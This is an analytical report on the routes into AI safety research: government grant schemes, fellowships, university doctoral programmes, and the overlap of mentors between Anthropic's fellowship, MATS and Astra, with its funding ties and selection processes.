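UK AISI reaches far more people through grants. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million and later grew to £27 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each.

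There were fewer than two applications per institution, so the interest can't have come only from a few safety groups in Berkeley, London and Oxford. This is some of the best evidence that a government program can reach beyond the fellowship network, because it is based on people who applied rather than people the organizers hoped to attract. It doesn't show how many applicants already had ties to that network, since an applicant from a university computer science department could be a MATS alumnus.

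The applications came from 42 countries, but the funded projects came from only 8, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some narrowing was unavoidable with 60 grants, and strong AI research is concentrated in a few countries, but applicants from countries without an established research base evidently had little chance of being funded.

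More encouragingly, the institute lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it funds. Two economists, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI control. Part of their work concerns what an AI system should remember, since its designers can deliberately make it forget, which an employer can't do with a person. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict than those of today's methods, because its behavior follows a known probability distribution.

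Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs, and researchers that senior would be unlikely to apply for a 12-week fellowship. The fund can bring a senior economist into AI safety for a year or two without asking them to leave their university, which MATS and Astra can't easily do.

The institute chose these examples to show the program's range, so they are not a random sample. The other project it highlighted, from LawZero, is closer to the existing field. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI says a separate assessment panel and selection board decide on grants, with checks for conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero. UK AISI has published a full list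 of awardees, so a researcher could check how many had taught or studied in MATS or Astra.

#### Who could apply and who chose

In the AI Security Institute's official call, *The Alignment Project*, the organizers welcomed everyone from experts to people "just beginning to explore" the subject. They mainly meant people new to alignment, who could include mathematicians with 20 years of experience. It was harder for people new to research to qualify. The institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required a lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host institution for the length of the grant. Doctoral students could join a project but could lead one only if the institution employed them. Asked about career changers with little research experience, the institute answered that it would judge each case individually but was less likely to approve applicants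 without evidence of successful work in the field.

Independent researchers could also apply, and the institute offered to pair them with an organization to handle the money. That helps someone with a good publication record and no university post, but is little help to an engineer who hopes to write a first paper, because applicants could not spend the grant on training. The institute expected teams to already have the skills that fellowships largely exist to teach.

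Newcomers can still join funded projects as doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. The grants can pay for their work, though not for a full four-year doctorate. UK AISI hasn't published figures on these hires, but if each of the 60 projects took on one or two, the first round would bring 60 to 120 junior researchers into alignment work, a substantial number compared with Anthropic's roughly 200 fellows. Professors would choose them through the usual academic network of supervisors and letters of recommendation, so they might never meet anyone from MATS.

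After an eligibility check, UK AISI's own researchers judged the short initial proposals, while an independent panel and a selection board handled the full ones. If the process ran as planned, the institute's staff made about 94% of the rejections. The original timetable allowed eight days between the deadline and the first results. Reviewers working at that speed may recognize the merit of familiar ideas more easily than that of unfamiliar ones, even when they want to bring in new disciplines.

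Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a research sponsor from the institute, who helped with the methods, budget and plan but did not sit on the final panel. Keeping sponsors off the panel was a sensible protection against favoritism, and their help gave outsiders some of the support that a well-connected applicant would get from friends. About 60% of the shortlisted proposals won funding.

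#### Where the money came from

The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and two British research agencies among the first funders. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, and Amazon promised up to £5 million in computing credits. The government's announcements give no amounts for the other companies.

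*The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's website for the fund, lists 16 supporters, and Coefficient Giving isn't one of them. Some of the supporters, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, are philanthropic bodies that specialize in AI safety, so the fund may well include money from people close to effective altruism. Even so, Coefficient Giving's absence is some evidence of independence, because a government fund that invites outside contributions could easily have taken its money.

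Company money raises a different concern, because Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to pay for research on problems in their own products. The rules also allowed individual funders to do their own extra scoring of applications. It isn't clear which funders, if any, did so.

Five of the advisory board's seven members hold academic posts, including Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. A sixth works at Google DeepMind. The seventh, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, the nonprofit from which Constellation grew. One seat for the older network seems modest, given how much of the early research on AI control came from Redwood.

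In February the government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for the summer, but the institute now considers a similar program unlikely in 2026. It still expects to offer other academic grants. Applicants rejected by a fellowship that runs three times a year can try again within months, but those rejected by the Alignment Project have no date for another round. The institute also didn't offer them individual feedback.

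UK AISI has also run smaller schemes. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025, that offers £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and nonprofits. It also describes a program of 20 projects on risks to systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. An earlier notice, the institute's *academic engagement*, invited outside researchers to propose joint projects with a CV, a 500-word statement and a list of publications. Someone without publications could hardly have competed for these places either.

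### Canada and other governments

Canada and Australia joined the UK's coalition through their own AI safety institutes. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, runs the Canadian institute's research program and also supports the Alignment Project. CIFAR mainly funds researchers at universities, so a Canadian newcomer would most likely enter government-supported safety research as a student or postdoctoral researcher in a funded professor's group.

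The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which offers traineeships, fixed-term contracts and secondments for national officials, but these are general ways into the Commission rather than training in safety research. Singapore's institute is part of a university and South Korea's is part of a state research institute, so researchers probably join both through ordinary jobs. Japan's is part of a government technology agency, and India's works through a network of universities and other partners. None of these four Asian institutes is known for a mentored fellowship like MATS.

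### How people join US CAISI

US CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency within the Department of Commerce. In a December 2025 notice, NIST asked people interested in working there to fill in a short form. It sought software engineers, AI researchers, cybersecurity and biosecurity experts, structural biologists, and scientists experienced in measuring how AI systems perform in real settings. It also encouraged anyone who thought they might be a good fit to get in touch.

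There is no separate route for people at the start of their careers. A young engineer could apply for a federal job, but the notice lists no internship, mentor or training period. Guest researchers usually stay on another organization's payroll, which suits a professor on leave better than a graduate looking for a first job. NIST also offers collaborations with nonprofits but didn't explain what they involve, so it's unclear whether a nonprofit could use one to pay for a junior researcher's time.

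US CAISI's priorities may give it a different applicant pool from MATS's. It tests AI models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, writes voluntary standards and studies how far to trust benchmark scores. A statistician or a virologist could contribute to that work without any interest in alignment. However, the center doesn't publish figures on its staff's backgrounds.

In one clear case of outside support, the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich became a senior adviser at US CAISI when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce said he would lead the institute's engagement with civil society while on public service leave from the university. A Stanford program called Scholars in Service helped make the leave possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor*. The institute has therefore accepted staff whose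 time an outside body helped to cover, though in this case that body was a university program and Reich was already a professor.

### Horizon's placements and the dispute over them

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, places people with technical knowledge in US government offices and think tanks. Its fellows do policy work, unlike those in research fellowships such as MATS. Horizon has received EA funding and has placed people in the department that contains US CAISI.

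In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommends Horizon on the grounds that the federal government hires slowly, through a confusing process, and pays scientists and technologists much less than companies do. By its account, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows, and many offices would otherwise have had to write rules for AI without anyone who understood it well.

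The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* presents the critics' case. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon $2.9 million to start up, and Good Ventures, another organization of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or the administration. Horizon has used this arrangement to place nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce.

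Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because fellows may help write laws that their funders have a stake in. The newspaper's main example is export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. One Horizon fellow worked on such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks also hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top chips.

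Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that the host office decides what a fellow works on. It also denies screening applicants for ideology. A source close to the organization told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic claims about AI.

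There is little evidence of influence. Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether its fellow had shaped the bill, and many Republican senators wanted to restrict chip sales to China independently of effective altruists. Horizon's reply doesn't fully settle the matter either, because a funder can affect policy without screening anyone's opinions, by paying for specialists in the subjects it considers urgent. An office that gets a free expert on AI risk will probably do more work on AI risk. Whether this is improper depends on how freely the office chooses and supervises the fellow, and on whether the public can see who pays.

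This evidence doesn't establish that the Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed anyone at US CAISI. The newspaper mentions the Department of Commerce, but that department contains both US CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, where one of the newspaper's two examples of fellows working on export controls was employed. Horizon's notice to applicants names several past hosts, including the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, but not US CAISI. The notice lists only some of Horizon's dozens of hosts, so a placement there remains possible.

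Stretton's objection could also apply, less strongly, to UK AISI's streams in MATS. EA money helped build MATS, which pays fellows who help a government team develop tests for AI models. The fellows do technical research on projects that civil servants largely defined, and they don't draft legislation. But the tests a government develops affect which dangers it notices, so it matters who trained the people building them.

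## University centers and their internships and doctoral places

Universities admit and supervise their own students, and some have their own money for newcomers to AI safety. A doctoral applicant can get a place, a stipend and years of supervision without applying to MATS or dealing with Constellation. However, the best-known university center in the field has relied heavily on grants from Coefficient Giving, and its former interns have done well in competitions for doctoral funding.

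| | CHAI internship | Future of Life Institute doctoral fellowship | Research degrees at Mila | King's and Imperial doctoral center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2017, at a center founded in 2016 | 2021 | Institute founded in 1993 | 2019 |
| Host | UC Berkeley, within its AI research group | Whichever university admits the fellow | Partner universities in Quebec | Computing departments of the two colleges |
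| Who selects | Individual mentors, after a general screening | The institute awards the money, a university the place | A professor, then the partner university | The colleges, from applicants who name a supervisor's project |
| What applicants must show | Grades, programming, mathematics and computer science | A plan to work on existential risk from AI | A fit with one professor's research | A good academic record and aptitude for the program |
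| Main funder | Coefficient Giving | The institute and a partner foundation | Canadian and Quebec public money | The UK's public research funder |
| Yearly intake | Roughly eight or more | Two to eight named fellows | One or two for one professor | 12 in 2022 |

### Berkeley's center and its internship

Stuart Russell was already a senior computer scientist when he proposed the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). He had about $2.1 million from the US defense research agency DARPA, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. When Open Philanthropy made CHAI's founding grant, it noted that most of this money was committed or soon would be, and that Russell didn't plan to announce a center without substantial new funds. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million. Open Philanthropy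 chose not to wait for the result, so a similar center might have started on public money instead.

Open Philanthropy hoped that a center at a major university, such as UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), would help researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, as fellowships are meant to do. In 2021 it renewed its support for CHAI with about $12 million over five years, partly for student training, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). That grant should run out about now, and CHAI's independence will depend partly on who funds it next.

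CHAI interns spend 12 to 16 weeks on a research project, usually under a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher. *CHAI internship applications are open due Nov 13* (2023), an announcement posted on the EA movement's forum, describes how CHAI chose them. Applicants sent a résumé, an academic transcript, and either a cover letter or a research proposal. CHAI considered their motivation, grades, experience and research potential, then gave the stronger applicants a programming test. Mentors interviewed the applicants who interested them and made their own offers. Applicants with several offers could choose among them.

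MATS mentors have similar power over admission, but CHAI put more weight on academic records and didn't list references among its required documents. CHAI (2020) asked for a background in mathematics and computer science, with machine learning research an advantage but not a requirement. Its standards have changed little since, and its pay hasn't changed since 2023. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a notice on the EA opportunities board, lists $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 for remote work. The Berkeley rate is about $1,150 a week, compared with $1,600 plus housing at MATS.

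Of the 60 former interns with biographies in CHAI's *Our People*, eight mention effective altruism, and four of them had helped run an EA group. Eight is a minimum, because biographies may leave out such ties. Several other interns had run student AI safety groups or worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival until it closed in 2024. But the interns also include a materials scientist, a physicist who had worked on detecting dark matter, and Berkeley undergraduates for whom CHAI was a lab on their own campus.

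CHAI's list of interns is incomplete. Michelle Li, now a doctoral student at Berkeley, describes herself as a former intern but isn't on it. CHAI names 72 people over nine years, including current interns. That averages eight a year, but the true intake was probably somewhat higher.

The internship can also help people move into roles where they select later applicants. Julian Yocum helped organize an AI alignment group at MIT, where his adviser was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had done his doctorate at CHAI. Yocum then interned at CHAI and began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2024, and CHAI now lists him as an intern mentor. Academic labs often recruit this way, whether or not they receive EA funding.

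CHAI covers subjects beyond the catastrophic risks that interest its main funder. Of the ten prospective mentors CHAI describes, two work on health care and one studies how search engines and social media affect public life, so an intern could join any of those three without much interest in human extinction.

### A doctoral center from an older branch of AI

In Imperial College London's *Safe & Trusted AI CDT* (2019), an existing research group announced that it would run a doctoral center in safe and trusted AI jointly with other groups at Imperial and King's College London. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, supports the center, and companies have committed more than £1 million.

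The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI specializes in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Researchers can inspect such a model step by step and sometimes prove that it will behave correctly, which they can't yet do for a large neural network. The center's *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI* defines a system as safe if there is some assurance that it behaves correctly. This definition covers much more than preventing catastrophe. For example, Wenxi Wu, who joined in 2022, published a paper on moving robots safely and quickly. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, doesn't fund work on preventing collisions between self-driving cars unless it is part of a wider plan to reduce existential risk.

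The London center is therefore more independent than CHAI, partly because it works on a different problem. It can count as a separate route into the field if "AI safety" is defined broadly, but fewer of its students would count if the term covers only catastrophic risk.

The center offers a four-year doctorate. Applicants to Imperial list the codes of projects that supervisors have proposed, or propose their own project with a supervisor. Meroño Peñuela (2021) advertised 12 fully funded places for September 2022. The center later limited international students to 30% of its studentships, which would leave them at most three places in a cohort of 12. The center welcomes people from industry or returning from a career break, according to the careers website Prospects, but they must commit to a full doctorate.

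The center has also taken up newer safety topics. Quercia (2024), in *PhD studentships on Responsible AI at King's College London*, advertised a project on "Constitutional AI", a term Anthropic uses for training a model to follow written principles. Quercia sought applicants with academic achievement and a passion for AI ethics and public health, and didn't mention catastrophic risk.

### Mila and the professor's choice

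Yoshua Bengio founded Mila in Montreal in 1993. It became a major center for neural network research, and some of its professors later took up AI safety. Mila awards no degrees, and according to its *MSc research*, its research students belong to partner universities, which handle formal admission.

Applicants usually need a professor to choose them first. According to Mila's *Supervision Requests*, applicants for research degrees submit a request between 15 October and 1 December, and professors choose whom to supervise. In the 2023–24 round, Mila notified successful applicants between January and April. They then had to apply separately to the university, sometimes very close to its deadline. Most would start in September, at least nine months after their first application. Some professors also accept direct inquiries. Interns, too, need a professor to select them before they can come.

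Each professor has few places. *Graduate Student Positions in Reinforcement Learning at PolyMtl and Mila* (Farahmand, 2024) advertised one or two for the following academic year. Another Montreal professor says in *Information for Prospective Students* that she accepts only doctoral students she can fund and answers only applications that clearly fit her research. She encourages students to seek outside funding but doesn't require them to have it before they apply.

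Professors are understandably cautious in choosing doctoral students because they may have to supervise and pay an unsuitable one for years, whereas a fellowship mentor who chooses badly loses a few months. Grades, publications and letters from known colleagues reduce that risk, but they can miss people who would do well after a late start.

Mila attracts different kinds of applicants depending on the supervisor. David Krueger, a professor there and a CHAI affiliate, works on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. A student who wants to study with him may have much the same background as a MATS applicant. Farahmand's notice concerned the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning and would have attracted a different group. Mila's admissions procedure is independent of the EA network in both cases, but its applicants may have ties to that network.

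### Money for doctoral students

A student with outside funding is much easier for a professor to accept. Since 2021 the Future of Life Institute has offered doctoral fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. According to the institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, each pays tuition for five years, a $40,000 annual stipend in the US, UK or Canada, and $10,000 for research expenses. The institute also refunds shortlisted candidates' application fees for up to five doctoral programs. Fellows must still gain admission to a university separately.

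The institute names 15 technical doctoral fellows: eight from 2022, three from 2023, and two each from 2024 and 2025. Six of them are also listed as former CHAI interns, and three of those six mentioned effective altruism in their CHAI biographies. CHAI may have helped the six win the fellowship, or both organizations may have recognized the same talent.

The fellowship is more independent of AI companies than of the existential risk community. Fellows must agree to donate half their gross pay to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind within two years. The institute considers such moves harmful, even when the person joins a safety team. It won't accept applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and it has given no date for reopening.

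The postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard University's Future of Life Institute is harder for an outsider to enter. The institute tells applicants to first find a mentor, usually a professor, who will commit in writing to support them.

University institutes have sometimes paid for doctorates themselves, as when the Future of Humanity Institute funded Joar Skalse's at Oxford. Skalse also interned at CHAI. Here too, the university admitted the student, but the safety community provided the money and some of the mentorship.

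### Whom academic admission helps

Academic selection favors recent graduates with strong grades, research experience and professors who know them well. Students must also live on a student's income. The Future of Life Institute pays a doctoral fellow $200,000 over five years, about as much as a fellow would earn in one year at Anthropic's weekly rate. The low pay will put off many people in mid-career.

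Some promising applicants also don't know how to present themselves to professors. The Chandar Research Lab, which has ties to Mila, runs *Grad App Help*, a program that pairs applicants from underrepresented groups with doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who comment on their CVs and application materials. The lab set it up because access to such guidance is unequal.

Universities can be more open than fellowships in other ways. CHAI accepts international interns and sponsors visas for its postdoctoral fellows, while Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows. Universities also don't always set higher academic standards. CHAI's interns don't need research experience, while the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit led by the Berkeley graduate Dan Hendrycks, listed a paper at a top machine learning conference as a sign of a good fit in its posting *Research Engineer Intern (Summer 2026)*.

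A doctorate also gives people time to change their minds. Rohin Shah began his at Berkeley on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software. He joined CHAI in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered, and later went to Google DeepMind. A fellowship that selects for interest in AI safety would not have chosen him at the start of his doctorate, but he already had a university place and supervision when his interests changed.

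### People who use both systems

Many researchers move between universities and fellowships. Owain Evans, a CHAI affiliate, mentors in both MATS and Astra. Daniel Filan, who studied under Russell and describes himself as interested in effective altruism, became a research manager at MATS. Alexandra Souly was a CHAI intern and now mentors in UK AISI's two MATS streams. Russell's assistant works at CHAI but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the nonprofit that handled early grants for MATS.

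Some people also take fellowships during or after a doctorate. The ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows* lists Puria Radmard, a doctoral student in computational neuroscience at Cambridge, and Lily Li, who finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Toronto and then took part in two other AI safety training programs, SPAR and ARENA. Her doctorate apparently did not replace the fellowship route. A survey would classify her as an academic entrant if it recorded only her degree, but as part of the older network if it recorded only her latest program.

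Some programs are hard to classify as either university or nonprofit programs. According to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, the initiative planned to pay up to 15 fellows $8,000 each for two months near Harvard Square. It offered some places jointly with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and with FutureTech, a research group at MIT. A fellow who lists a university on a CV may therefore have entered through a nonprofit's selection process.

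### Formal rules and informal ties

CHAI keeps its internship formally separate from doctoral admission. *Work With Us* tells prospective students to apply to Berkeley's ordinary graduate programs and says CHAI can't review their applications. Applicants may mention their interest in CHAI and can discuss supervision once admitted. Yet at least four of the 20 doctoral students CHAI lists were previously its interns. An internship can produce a paper, a strong letter and a supervisor who already knows the applicant, which are all legitimate advantages in doctoral admission.

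The published rules at CHAI, Mila and the London center don't require a background in effective altruism. CHAI's postdoctoral fellowship requires a doctorate, strong publications and two academic referees, but not earlier work on controlling AI. The rules don't show who wrote the successful applicants' recommendation letters, how many applicants had already been through a fellowship, or whom a professor had in mind before the call opened.

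Even an open call can favor people with contacts. CHAI (2024) announced a policy internship on 2 April with a deadline of 17 April. Any student could apply, but one who had already heard about it from a mentor would have had more than 15 days to prepare.

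## Mentor lists compared

Mentors are the easiest of the five layers of lineage to count, because Anthropic, MATS and Astra all publish names. Nine of the 12 potential mentors Anthropic listed for its safety fellowship in May 2026 have also been on MATS's lists. None of the seven listed for its reinforcement learning fellowship have. These numbers are consistent with a shared network, but they could also result from a small supply of supervisors.

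### The overlap share

The overlap share is the number of a lab program's mentors who also mentor in an EA-founded program, divided by all the mentors on the lab's list. If L is the set of mentors on the lab's list and E is the set of people who mentor in MATS or Astra, then:

overlap share = |L ∩ E| ÷ |L|

The top line shows the number of people in both sets, and a mentor who has taught in both MATS and Astra counts once. The counts below include past and current cohorts because contacts continue after a cohort ends.

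The nine shared names would be a much smaller share of MATS's list, at most 9%, because MATS's *Summer 2026* gives 100 mentors for that cohort. A fellow at Anthropic is therefore likely to have a mentor who also teaches in MATS, while most MATS fellows have mentors with no role in Anthropic's program.

### Anthropic's safety mentors

Eight of the nine matches come from a single MATS stream. MATS's *Anthropic* lists the stream's 11 mentors, all employees of the company, and eight of them were also on Anthropic's own safety list in May. The ninth match is Nina Panickssery. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* lists her among the mentors confirmed by summer 2025 for the winter 2026 cohort. Sam Bowman isn't on that early list, but he is in *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the later call for the same cohort. Ethan Perez was already listed as a mentor in *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*.

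| Anthropic safety mentor, May 2026 | On MATS lists | On Astra lists |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Benton | Winter 2026, current | 2026 |
| Sam Bowman | Winter 2026, current | No |
| Trenton Bricken | Current | No |
| Kyle Fish | Current | No |
| Logan Graham | No | No |
| Samuel Marks | Winter 2026, current | No |
| Nina Panickssery | Winter 2026 | No |
| Ethan Perez | Winter 2023–24, winter 2026, current | Early 2024 |
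| Sara Price | Current | No |
| Fabien Roger | Current | No |
| Jascha Sohl-Dickstein | No | No |
| Alex Tamkin | No | No |

The overlap share is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. Including Astra doesn't change the count, because Benton and Perez are already counted through MATS. Checking more of MATS's past cohorts could raise the share but not lower it.

The figure depends on the version of Anthropic's list. In March, Anthropic listed 15 safety mentors: the same 12 plus Jan Leike, Nicholas Carlini and Collin Burns. Carlini mentors in MATS, so the share was at least 10 of 15, or 67%. By May, Anthropic had removed all three from the safety list and put Carlini under security, which raised the safety share to 75%.

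For the 2024 pilot, Anthropic named 13 potential mentors, at least eight of whom have been on a MATS mentor list. Only two of the 13, Perez and Evan Hubinger, were on MATS's list for the winter before the announcement. Hubinger has the oldest tie to MATS, as he was its only mentor in 2021. Some of the others may have started mentoring in MATS during 2024, before the pilot, and the lists for that year would show how many.

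Anthropic's researchers take part in MATS as a group, with one application form, and consider each applicant for every mentor in the stream, so the nine matches also aren't nine separate decisions. An earlier version of this arrangement appears in MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, whose 13 listed mentors all work at Anthropic despite the name. Anthropic ran the opening session, at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere proposed projects. Fellows then had about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences, and whoever proposed a project became its main mentor.

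Anthropic's own fellowship works in much the same way, so the company runs something close to it inside MATS. A single agreement between Anthropic and MATS could explain eight of the nine matches.

### Security and reinforcement learning

The older network formed around safety research, so even if it supplied mentors for all of Anthropic's fellowships, Anthropic's safety mentors should overlap with MATS more than its engineers do. The lists are consistent with this. In June, Anthropic named seven potential mentors for reinforcement learning: Ruhua Jiang, Kaidi Cao, Sunny Duan, David Brandfonbrener, Colt Steele, Dino Distefano and Will Williams. None of them appears on the MATS or Astra lists compared here.

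Security falls in between. Two of the five security mentors Anthropic named in May, Carlini and Keri Warr, have mentored in MATS. Warr leads a security engineering team at Anthropic. MATS's *Keri Warr* describes Warr's separate stream on protecting AI models from theft and detecting insider threats.

| Anthropic list | Mentors also on MATS or Astra lists | All mentors listed | Overlap share |
|---|---|---|---|
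| Safety pilot, 2024 | 8 | 13 | 62% |
| Safety, March 2026 | 10 | 15 | 67% |
| Safety, May 2026 | 9 | 12 | 75% |
| Security, May 2026 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning, June 2026 | 0 | 7 | 0% |

The safety and reinforcement learning lists differ too much in their overlap with the older programs for chance to explain it. The May safety list and the June reinforcement learning list have 19 names, nine of them shared with the older programs. None of those nine is among the seven names on the reinforcement learning list. If the nine had fallen at random among the 19, the probability of this would be C(10,7) ÷ C(19,7), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. That is 120 ÷ 50,388, or about 0.2%.

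But the gap doesn't show why the safety mentors overlap so much. MATS trains safety researchers and has little reason to recruit an engineer who builds training environments for Claude, so the overlap for reinforcement learning would be low under almost any explanation. A high overlap there, or among the mentors for machine learning systems, would be more informative, because it would suggest that personal ties mattered even in subjects where MATS had little reason to recruit.

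### Astra's mentors in 2026

Constellation's page for Astra listed 24 mentors in April 2026, three of them from Coefficient Giving, the program's main funder. By June, two people had left the list and 23 had joined, bringing the total to 45. Of these, 11 were in empirical research and 34 in strategy and governance.

According to a note below the list, three of the 11 empirical mentors take part through their employers' own safety fellowships: Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, and Joe Benton of Anthropic. Benton's place on the Astra list therefore partly reflects Anthropic's program and shouldn't count as separate evidence of a tie. Of the other eight mentors, five work at Redwood Research, two at Truthful AI, Owain Evans's research group, and one at SecureBio.

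At least five of these 11 (Benton, Korbak, Evans, Jan Betley and Buck Shlegeris) were also on MATS's early list for winter 2026. Astra's empirical mentors therefore have an overlap share of at least 45%, compared with 75% for Anthropic's safety mentors. The overlap share measures the proportion of a program's mentors who also mentor at MATS, so a company that sends a large group to MATS will score high whatever its origins. Anthropic's higher share does not mean that its fellowship is more of an EA program than Astra.

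The strategy list has a more direct tie to effective altruism. Thirteen of its 34 mentors, or 38%, work for Coefficient Giving, so the funder's staff help train people who may later apply to it for grants or jobs. Grantmakers are well placed to see which work nobody is doing and can steer fellows toward it. But they also have their own ideas about which work matters, and fellows who hope for funding have a reason to agree.

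Astra also draws mentors from its former fellows. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began the scenario that became AI 2027 while they were fellows, and both now mentor in strategy. Aryan Bhatt worked under Shlegeris as a fellow, joined Redwood, and now runs a team there and mentors alongside him.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd call this a "chain of trust". MATS's staff therefore don't need to be experts in every branch of safety research, though they oversee each step. MATS has since added a central review of applications before the mentors' interviews.

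For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of about 223 fellows, while MATS expected to have 80 places. The staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited 12. The advisers came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. They declared conflicts of interest, rated applicants on a scale of 1 to 10, mostly in their own fields, and could suggest how many fellows each applicant should have. At least three advisers reviewed every application but one.

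MATS usually accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected its advisers were biased. It accepted one late applicant, after the point when it had expected to settle the numbers, because that person was very prominent in the field.

MATS accepted 38 mentors, about 44% of those who applied, and ended up with 77 fellows. It had accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, but by winter 2026 it accepted only 27%.

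The advisers' ratings changed the mix of research. MATS accepted 11 of the 18 applicants in oversight and control but only 7 of the 24 in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The advisers' own fields don't seem to explain the difference, since six of the 12 worked on control or red-teaming and six worked on some kind of interpretability. The advisers may have judged the interpretability applicants to be weaker or thought the area already had enough mentors.

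Filan and Kidd at first withheld the advisers' names. One reader objected that summary figures on the advisers' fields and employers gave outsiders too little information to check the chain, and asked for names. MATS answered that anonymity let advisers rate people honestly, as in academic peer review. The reader replied that anonymous review is recent in science and doesn't have a great record, and suggested letting advisers choose to be named. MATS later named 10 of the 12 advisers, and the other two asked to stay anonymous.

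The programs are closely connected through their mentors and advisers. Perez advised MATS on whom to accept as mentors, and so did Shlegeris, who mentors in both MATS and Astra. For summer 2025 MATS added Nate Thomas, the co-founder of Constellation. Five of the ten named advisers were also on the early mentor list for winter 2026. MATS ignored advisers' ratings of themselves. But even without a conflict of interest, advisers who work on similar questions may all give high marks to the same kind of project, and they could all give a 5 to an applicant with an unfamiliar approach.

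Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a comparable account of how it chooses mentors. Anthropic explains how fellows and mentors find each other, but not how a researcher becomes a mentor. Managers may ask for volunteers. Anthropic's 2024 announcement mentioned earlier projects with outside collaborators, on topics such as jailbreaks and whether models can report on their own inner states. Staff who had supervised those projects would have been obvious people to ask. If some of them had found their collaborators through MATS, Anthropic's mentor list would have overlapped with that of MATS from the start.

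### Common lineage or a small supply of mentors

The overlap could come from common lineage or from scarcity, and the two explanations lead to different predictions. Common lineage would mean that the lab programs got their mentors from the older network. People trained in MATS or Astra may have taken jobs at the companies and then taught there, or organizers may have recruited people they already knew. Scarcity would mean that the companies had few other people to ask.

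| Observation | Common lineage would predict | Scarcity would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors' own training | Many were once MATS or Astra fellows | Most trained in ordinary doctoral programs or industry jobs |
| Order of events | They taught in MATS before the company hired them | The company hired them first, and MATS then asked |
| Qualified staff without MATS experience | The company passes over many of them | Few exist, or the company uses them as well |
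| A change of employer | The mentor keeps teaching in the older program | The mentor teaches wherever the new employer needs it |

There is no general shortage of volunteer mentors. MATS received 87 applications to mentor in winter 2024–25, and another 115 people applied for the following summer. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 57 mentors, about half the number of applicants, worked with 98 fellows that summer. MATS grew from 15 mentors in summer 2023 to 100 in summer 2026. One reader of Filan and Kidd's account had assumed that senior researchers were too busy to supervise and found the number of applicants "wild".

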